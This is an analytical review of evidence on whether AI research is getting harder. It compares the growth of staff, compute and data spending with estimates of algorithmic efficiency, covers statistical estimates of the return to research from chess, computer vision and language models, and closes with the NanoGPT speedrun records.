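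Ord predicted in October 2025 that cheap gains from RL would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute. The best ECI score rose from about 150 then to 162 by June 2026. That is about 18 points a year, slightly faster than the average since reasoning models appeared. Companies have not published enough about their training to show how much of the gain came from more RL compute, better methods or longer reasoning.

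## Measurements of AI's inputs and of algorithmic progress

To judge whether AI research is getting harder, researchers have to compare how fast its inputs have grown with how fast algorithmic efficiency has improved. AI companies publish little about either. Most figures on inputs come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company filings, press reports and chip sales. Figures on efficiency are even less certain, because researchers infer them from the part of AI progress that compute does not explain.

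### Staff

The estimate that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year counts all employees. Tadepalli cites similar growth since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, about 2.3-fold a year for OpenAI and 2.4-fold for AI laboratories in general. Cunningham and colleagues point out that headcount need not track the number of researchers. A company with a popular product has to hire salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so its research staff may have grown more slowly than its total staff.

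According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Part of the gap between company and sector growth is probably due to people changing jobs. When a researcher leaves an older technology company for OpenAI, OpenAI's headcount rises but the sector's doesn't. Companies also learn from each other's papers and products, so it isn't obvious whether company or sector headcount better explains progress across the field. Estimates of the return to research depend heavily on which one is used.

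### Chips, spending and training runs

Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, but newer data suggest a slowdown. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge in sales, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at about that rate too. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI notes that this further slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

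The world's total computing capacity is only a rough guide to what the leading companies have. Their spending on compute has grown faster, by about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

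These sums understate the growth in calculations, because chips keep getting cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, tripling spending in a year would buy 3.9 times as many calculations. But the sums may overstate the growth in research, because they include the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

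Training compute has the longest record. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. There is little data on models released after 2024. The largest training run in that estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. If the trend had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 calculations, but the companies have not published enough for outsiders to check.

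Training compute has outgrown the supply of chips partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies have also put more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Together, larger sites and longer runs would raise training compute 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed trend. Runs cannot lengthen indefinitely, so the growth that comes from longer runs is temporary.

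### How much compute goes to research

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs, which produce the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checks whether this was unusual by studying MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

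Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of calculations it took. A typical chip in their data can do about 10^15 calculations a second but achieves perhaps a quarter of that in practice, or about 9 × 10^17 an hour. A run of 10^24 calculations therefore takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. By this method, final runs made up 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent.

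The other 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute, often described as experiments, also includes generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released, because Denain and Wu calculated it by subtraction. It is also a share of spending rather than calculations, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many calculations as a dollar spent on a final run, a 90 percent share of spending would be about 82 percent of the calculations.

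It is also not a share of all research spending, which includes salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is right and 90 percent of the remaining two-thirds went to experiments, experiments would account for about 60 percent of the total.

The least documented input is the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of research budgets, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. Estimates of research effort from after 2024 have to include this input, which earlier estimates could safely ignore.

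Adjusting a company's total research budget for inflation would remove the need to count the inputs separately. But no standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

| Input | Yearly growth | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading companies | 2- to 3-fold | 2023–2025 | Includes people who do no research |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | Estimate from early 2026 | Includes chips that leading companies do not use |
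| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Same |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3-fold | Estimate from November 2026 | Includes serving customers |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 | Includes serving customers |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 | Few data after 2024 |

### Efficiency as a residual

Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity by taking the growth in output and subtracting the growth they would expect from the extra workers and machines. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the usual way of measuring algorithmic efficiency, in which researchers take the rise in AI capability, subtract the part they would expect from extra training compute, and estimate how much more compute it would have taken to produce the rest.

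Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the assumed effect of compute on capability. Suppose the best ECI score rises 14 points in a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, compute explains about 10 of the 14. Producing the other 4 with compute alone would have taken 1.9 times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose 1.9-fold. If a tenfold increase adds only 8 points, as in the Llama 3.1 family, the same data imply that compute explains about 5 points and efficiency rose more than 12-fold.

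Under this method, anything that raises measured capability without raising measured training compute counts as algorithmic progress. That includes new network designs, but also cleaner data, longer reasoning when people use the model, and training aimed at popular benchmarks. Underestimating a model's training compute also makes its algorithms look better than they are.

### Estimates from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year

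In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI collects the published estimates and divides most of them into two groups by method.

One method tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that minimum fell from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 calculations in a year, efficiency rose fivefold. Only a few models set such records, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, using about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair, a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

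*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies this method to many capability levels and averages the slopes using subjective weights. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 60-fold a year, halving every two months. This is the speed at which developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. They can copy the leaders' methods and train on the output of the leaders' models, so the rate may be much higher than the leaders' own rate of improvement.

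The other method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Epoch AI summarizes on its website, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain researchers usually round to threefold a year. Over that period, efficiency gains contributed less to performance than growth in compute did.

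Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale underlies the ECI, later estimated a sixfold yearly gain with their main statistical model. A simpler regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between AI models gave about tenfold. The main model assumes that all companies have equally good software at any time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In the study of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain.

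*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with freely downloadable models fell about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists this figure alongside the eight-month halving time and an informal guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three rates are similar, but the halving time concerns training compute, Gundlach's figure concerns the price of running a model, and Amodei's is a guess. They therefore support each other less strongly than three measurements of the same quantity would.

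Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho bases this judgment on the whole literature and admits that it might change from day to day. The estimate is higher than most older figures partly because it includes training after the initial stage on text, which those figures mostly omit. Early reasoning models matched earlier models' scores on some science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

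In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested algorithmic methods directly rather than inferring efficiency from a collection of released models. They found different rates of algorithmic progress for small and large models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training on text | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold with updated data |
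| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5-fold | 2- to 40-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | 60-fold | Varies widely by capability level |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Initial training on text | 1.5-fold | Not given |
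| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Initial training on text | 2.5-fold | Not given |

Measured progress has probably sped up since the older estimates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that on three of four capability measures, reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. If training compute has not sped up too, the part of progress that compute doesn't explain must have grown. But companies began using much more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at about the same time, so some of the apparent jump in efficiency may be uncounted compute.

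### Improvements that need large models

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, as estimated, DeepSeek-V3 should need about a million times less compute than GPT-2 to reach the same capability. That is odd because, as Ho points out, their designs don't look that different.

Earlier work estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by training models with and without the main inventions of the period. In small models, the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

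The gains were much larger in experiments comparing how two designs improve as they are trained with more compute. One was the Transformer, which today's language models use, and the other was the LSTM, an older design. At 10^15 calculations, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to predict text equally well, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times as much.

The scaling law for loss shows why this happens. Suppose the gap between a model's loss and its floor shrinks as C^(−κ₁) with an old method and as C^(−κ₂) with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(κ₂/κ₁). Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

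gain ∝ C^(κ₂/κ₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If κ₂ is 1.4 times κ₁, the gain grows as C^0.4, or about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew at about this rate.

As a result, measured efficiency can rise without any new discoveries. If a company trains the same Transformer architecture with 4.5 times more compute each year, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.5^0.4, or about 1.8, each year. A researcher who calculates the residual would record this as algorithmic progress, although the company only bought more chips. If training compute stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop.

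Gundlach and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to changes whose benefit grows with scale. They explain a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli calculates that the scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6, or 9 percent a year, for everything else. Most of the gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the later correction of the balance between model size and training data.

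Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an extreme formula, in which C now stands for capability and T for training compute:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability here only while A is smaller than T. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising both to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100. AI researchers, however skilled, would then soon need more chips to make further progress.

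But past progress may have favored large models because companies expected to train them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers had little reason to look for methods that would help only with far more compute than anyone could afford. By the same logic, a company whose compute stopped growing would have more reason to look for gains at its existing scale. The historical record cannot show how many such gains researchers would find.

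The measurements are also limited. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 calculations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 10^23, and the relationship could change over those five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test post-training, and they took their figure for the effect of better data from other studies. Still, their finding fits what developers report. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". To identify these, companies have to test ideas in large, expensive experiments.

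### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers another explanation for the fast estimates. He argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers once trained language models on barely filtered web pages. They now clean and select the text, and add artificial examples aimed at the tasks they want the model to perform. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and that the data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

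Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, shows how much compute good data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT while using about 3 percent of its training compute. This counts as a 33-fold gain in efficiency only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also cannot explain how the best models improve if they have no stronger model to learn from.

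Ho accepts that data matter a great deal but doubts that they explain all of the progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data still found very rapid progress. Scale-dependent methods can't explain all of it either, because capabilities kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. Better data seems a more likely reason for that year's improvement.

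If Millidge is right, data is an important input that researchers are leaving out. Companies buy data much as they buy chips, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no figures on this spending. An estimate that counts only staff and compute will credit researchers with improvements that came from a larger data budget. How long such improvements can continue depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to give a one-time boost. They think it may be easier to keep expanding the supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning, especially if AI systems can help write them.

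### Falling gains on a test with a maximum score

Some authors compare spending directly with benchmark scores instead of measuring algorithmic efficiency. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which disputes predictions of an intelligence explosion, uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi concludes that research effort is bringing diminishing returns.

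The gains had to shrink as scores approached 100 percent. Suppose a model's ability grows by the same amount every year, and its score follows the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. Starting from 50 percent, it might score 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent in the next four years. Its yearly gains would fall from 23 percentage points to 3, even though its ability grew steadily. In the last year it would eliminate more than half of its remaining mistakes, which might be as difficult as any of the earlier steps. The gains would have shrunk in the same way if spending had stayed flat, so they can't be used to measure what the extra money achieved.

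The spending figures are weak too. El Louadi combines estimates from several market-research firms, and the last one is a projection.

In contrast, Epoch AI found that progress sped up over the same years on three measures without a low ceiling: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The first three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

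El Louadi could still be right that AI research is getting harder. Spending has risen enormously, and if algorithmic efficiency has grown only at a constant rate, β is above zero, as it was for computer chips. Testing this requires a measure of output that can keep rising as long as the technology improves.

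## Statistical estimates of the return to AI research

On the steady path of the law of motion, the return to research r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most estimates of r for AI use this ratio or a close variant, because researchers usually know little about a field beyond its average rate of progress. In the simplest model, AI systems can sustain their own acceleration only if r is above 1, and most published estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is.

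### Dividing two growth rates

The return r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both measured in log points. Tadepalli puts growth in research effort at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, the rate at which staff at leading AI companies has grown since late 2022. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by ln 3, or 1.10 log points, so r is 1.10/0.86, or about 1.3. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, r is about 0.5, and if it grows tenfold, r is about 2.7. Published estimates of efficiency growth cover this whole range.

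The choice of effort measure matters just as much. The next table repeats the calculation for three measures. The last column combines staff with experimental compute, with a two-thirds weight on compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, research staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) | r, staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | r, staff and compute (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
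| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With the same threefold gain, r can be anywhere from just under 1 to more than 5. Ideally the data would show which measure of effort best explains progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried this kind of test in *Estimating Idea Production* and found that a measure of effort often explains progress no better than assuming effort has no effect.

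### Computer chess

Erdil and his colleagues found one kind of software with enough data to estimate λ and β separately. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and his colleagues measure effort by the number of tests completed each day. To measure output, they convert gains in Stockfish's Elo rating, a standard score of playing strength, into equivalent gains in speed. They count about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because running the program twice as fast would raise its rating by roughly that much. Their data contain 255 observations between 2013 and 2024.

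Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the law of motion that allows for random variation and sudden jumps. They needed the jumps because Stockfish's efficiency leaped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli converts this into a 95 percent interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

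With an r of 0.83, the 23 percent annual growth in the number of Stockfish tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year in the long run. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year, partly because of the jump in 2020, so the fitted model implies that progress would have to slow. Dividing 55 by 23 gives a ratio of 2.4, but this is misleading as an estimate of r because Stockfish was not on a steady path.

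Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the data behind it are the best. The evidence that tests affect progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but not overwhelming. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that left out the number of tests. They chose that cutoff so that the fitted data would include the 2020 jump. Developers may also run more tests when they expect large improvements, so progress may partly cause effort. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

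The chess estimate also differs from the others in how it measures effort. It counts tests, which are experiments run on a computer, so it measures the return to experiments more than the return to researchers. An AI company that hired more people without buying more chips might get a return lower than 0.83, or higher if it had too few researchers to plan all its good experiments.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

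For most software, nobody has recorded efficiency often enough to repeat the chess analysis. Erdil and colleagues studied four fields where they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Two are branches of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they measured how much practice a system needs. The other two are SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. In all four fields, they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the topic.

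The law of motion has three unknown parameters, which a single growth rate cannot determine. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that better fit the data.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r by simple division | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
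| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Before any data were included, the model's 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5. One growth rate narrowed this range so much because Erdil and colleagues set up the model so that steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency was the typical outcome, which pulls r toward the simple ratio. The intervals therefore depend partly on the same assumption that failed for chess, where the simple ratio was nearly three times too high.

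SAT solvers are the only one of the four with an interval entirely above 1, and they have the weakest output data. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time by combining the usual doubling time for Moore's law with another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The median values of λ in these fields run from 1.3 to 2.1. Taken literally, these values imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. However, the intervals are so wide (0.3 to 6 for computer vision) that they barely constrain λ.

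### Language models

Tadepalli lists two 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who applied the Bayesian method with published papers as the measure of effort. They found an r of 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). The vision figure is below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues got by counting authors.

The language-model estimate is the strongest statistical evidence that r exceeds 1 for current AI, but it depends on using papers to measure research effort, which leaves out most of what an AI company spends on research. Measuring effort by staff and compute combined, as in the first table, gives an r of 0.96 if efficiency triples every year, about half the estimate from papers.

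The combined measure depends on the weight given to compute. The two-thirds weight is roughly compute's share of research spending, but a spending share equals an input's contribution to research only under assumptions such as competitive markets. Another way to estimate the weight is to ask researchers how much a cut in compute would slow them down. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight of only 0.22, because 10^0.22 is about 1/0.6. With that weight, the same threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of about 1.2.

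More pessimistic answers about compute do not necessarily lower r, because the other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4 on compute. Suppose also that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, compute grows fourfold, and labor grows only 1.6-fold after discounts for weaker new hires and duplicated work. Effort then grows about 2.3-fold a year, and r is 1.5. This estimate isn't quite comparable with the others, which count duplication as part of r instead of subtracting it from labor first.

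Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by staff growth of 0.86. The numerator is a weighted average of four published rates:

| Source of the efficiency rate | Log points a year | Weight | r if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.2 |
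| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Gains for language models that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.1 |

The first rate gets the most weight because the price of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. But it covers only a few freely available models from April 2024 to November 2025. The other three rates cover roughly a decade from 2012, while the staff figure starts in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing the older rates by recent staff growth understates r for that period.

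The interval around 1.07 is also too narrow because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty reported for each source but adds nothing for the disagreement between them. The resulting range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, excludes one of the four rates that went into it. In 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, r exceeds 1, but that figure reflects the chosen inputs and is not the probability that the real r exceeds 1.

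### Adjusting the estimates by judgment

Historical ratios may not describe a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to adjust for this difference in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought. They start from the estimates for chess, vision and the other software fields, and add one for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. They advise taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt" because most programmers don't develop new algorithms, and close to half of the classes of algorithm hardly improved at all.

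Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate because training efficiency leaves out both the improvements developers make after initial training, through fine-tuning and better tools, and the new abilities they create. Accounting for each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is an r of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

Davidson and Houlden's later report combines these adjustments in a single series of calculations. It defines a doubling of AI software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

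| Step | Reason for the change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision, from Epoch AI | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Multiply by about 0.75 | Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers cannot look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
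| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought divides and multiplies the final figure by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This range reflects Forethought's judgment and is not a statistical interval.

The final value is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first multiplier combines an estimate of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments with an estimate of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

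The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI, using another method, found a halving time of nine months. The difference could come from gains that appear only at larger scales, as Davidson and Houlden assume, but the studies also covered different periods.

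Their last step is the most speculative. It assumes that software can become about ten billion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain. The available data don't show r falling in this pattern in any field. If returns held up until software was close to the limit, r would still be 1.7 in 2030.

### Which way the errors push

Several errors make r look too high. When researchers count people but not compute, they understate input growth and credit people with progress that came from running more experiments. Leaving out spending on data has the same effect. Efficiency gains that appear only because companies trained larger models also inflate measured software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and compute grew together over the period these estimates cover,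 which makes it hard to separate their contributions. Removing every gain that depends on scale would make r look too low, because researchers still had to invent the Transformer before larger training runs could reveal its advantage.

Other errors make r look too low. AI companies build on work by researchers in universities and neighboring fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network that researchers popularized in computer vision. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at the leading companies, so counting it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. The size of this correction depends on how useful outside ideas are at the scale of the largest models. Headcount also exaggerates the growth in effort if new hires are less able than earlier ones.

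The assumption of a steady path can bias r in either direction. Rearranging the law of motion gives the exact correction:

r = g_A/g_R + (growth rate of g_A)/(β · g_R)

The first term is the simple ratio, and the second is positive if progress is speeding up and negative if it is slowing down. Suppose efficiency is currently tripling every year, effort is growing by 0.86 log points, β is 1, and the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 0.2 log points a year. The simple ratio is then 1.3, but the true r is about 1.5. For Stockfish, the second term is about −1.6.

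The same correction applies to studies that assume a constant rate of progress because they have only an average. AI progress has probably sped up since reasoning models appeared, so these studies may underestimate r, but only to the extent that researchers, rather than uncounted compute, caused the speed-up.

Most studies measure efficiency in training models, but efficiency in running them is the most relevant kind. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two, so it isn't clear which way r would move if studies measured running efficiency. A full estimate would have to include both, since more efficient training can also produce more capable AI researchers.

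Even a correct estimate of the historical r might not apply to a company with AI researchers. Economists have tested the law of motion mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates that automated research could produce. Replacing people with AI systems while compute stays fixed also increases only one input to research, so the return to that change can be well below r.

### Comparison with chips and the whole economy

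Most central estimates for AI software fall between the two best-known cases from economics. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 5 for chip density and about 0.3 for the US economy. Forethought cites similar figures for the cost of computing, which historically halved about seven times per doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both figures may be too high. Eth and Davidson conclude that the return for AI software may not be far below that for hardware. Their range of 1 to 4 reasonably supported this, but with the later estimate of 1.2, software would have only about a quarter of the return to chip research.

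Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the US economy and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original result, but they could not estimate λ and β separately. Research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly since 1948 that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. A test with so little information would often miss a real effect, so this result doesn't make it likely that research is useless.

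AI data have the same problem. If effort and efficiency both follow straight lines on a logarithmic chart, researchers can estimate r from the slopes but not λ or β, even with many years of data. Only a change in the growth of effort, such as one caused by a hiring freeze or a sudden chip shortage, could let them estimate how strongly and quickly progress responds.

Even so, there is good reason to think β is above zero for AI. If β were zero and λ were 0.5, the tenfold growth in computer vision researchers that Besiroglu studied would have roughly tripled the pace of progress, but progress did not visibly speed up. In chess, where Erdil and colleagues estimated β directly, the estimate is about seven standard errors above zero. Their estimates for four other software fields are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method allowed only positive values of β.

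Whether r exceeds 1 remains unsettled. The central estimates for chess, computer vision and language models run from 0.8 to 1.9, and most of their intervals include 1. The language-model interval that excludes 1 depends on counting papers.

This uncertainty matters much more for whether AI could sustain its own progress than for the inputs needed to stay on trend. On a steady path, research effort has to keep growing at its current rate to maintain the current pace of progress, whatever the value of r. If a company's staff and experimental compute have together been growing 3.2-fold a year, they have to keep growing at that rate, whether efficiency has been rising 1.5-fold or tenfold a year.

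## Tests on small research problems with repeated records

Some research problems have a fixed goal, a public score and a dated list of improvements. Anyone can see how much each change helped, and contributors can say roughly how long each one took. The best-documented example in AI is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train on eight Nvidia H100 chips until the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. They can change the model's design, the training method and the software, but not the chips or the target.

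### The NanoGPT records

The speedrun began in May 2024 with a training time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, according to a review by METR (2026). By late October the record was 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes cutting it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on n-grams, or short sequences of tokens. The table shows some of the records.

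| Record | Change | Time afterward (seconds) | Reduction | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon, a new method of adjusting the model's parameters | 1,494 | 21% | Invented in the speedrun |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool | 300 | 30% | Imported |
| 18 | A lower cap on the model's raw output scores | 204 | 4.8% | One changed setting |
| 32 | Better coordination between chips, and other adjustments | 157.5 | 1.2% | AI system and a human |
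| 46 | A schedule for the amount of text per training step | 132 | 2.0% | Adapted from earlier research |
| October 2026 | N-gram hints | 6.7 | 83% | Brunborg |

METR classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon alone made training 1.26 times faster, about as much as the 19 or so later inventions combined. Contestants seem to have started by catching up with published research, and then had to rely more on their own ideas.

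Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, but found them similar to typical human contributions from the same period. One system discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

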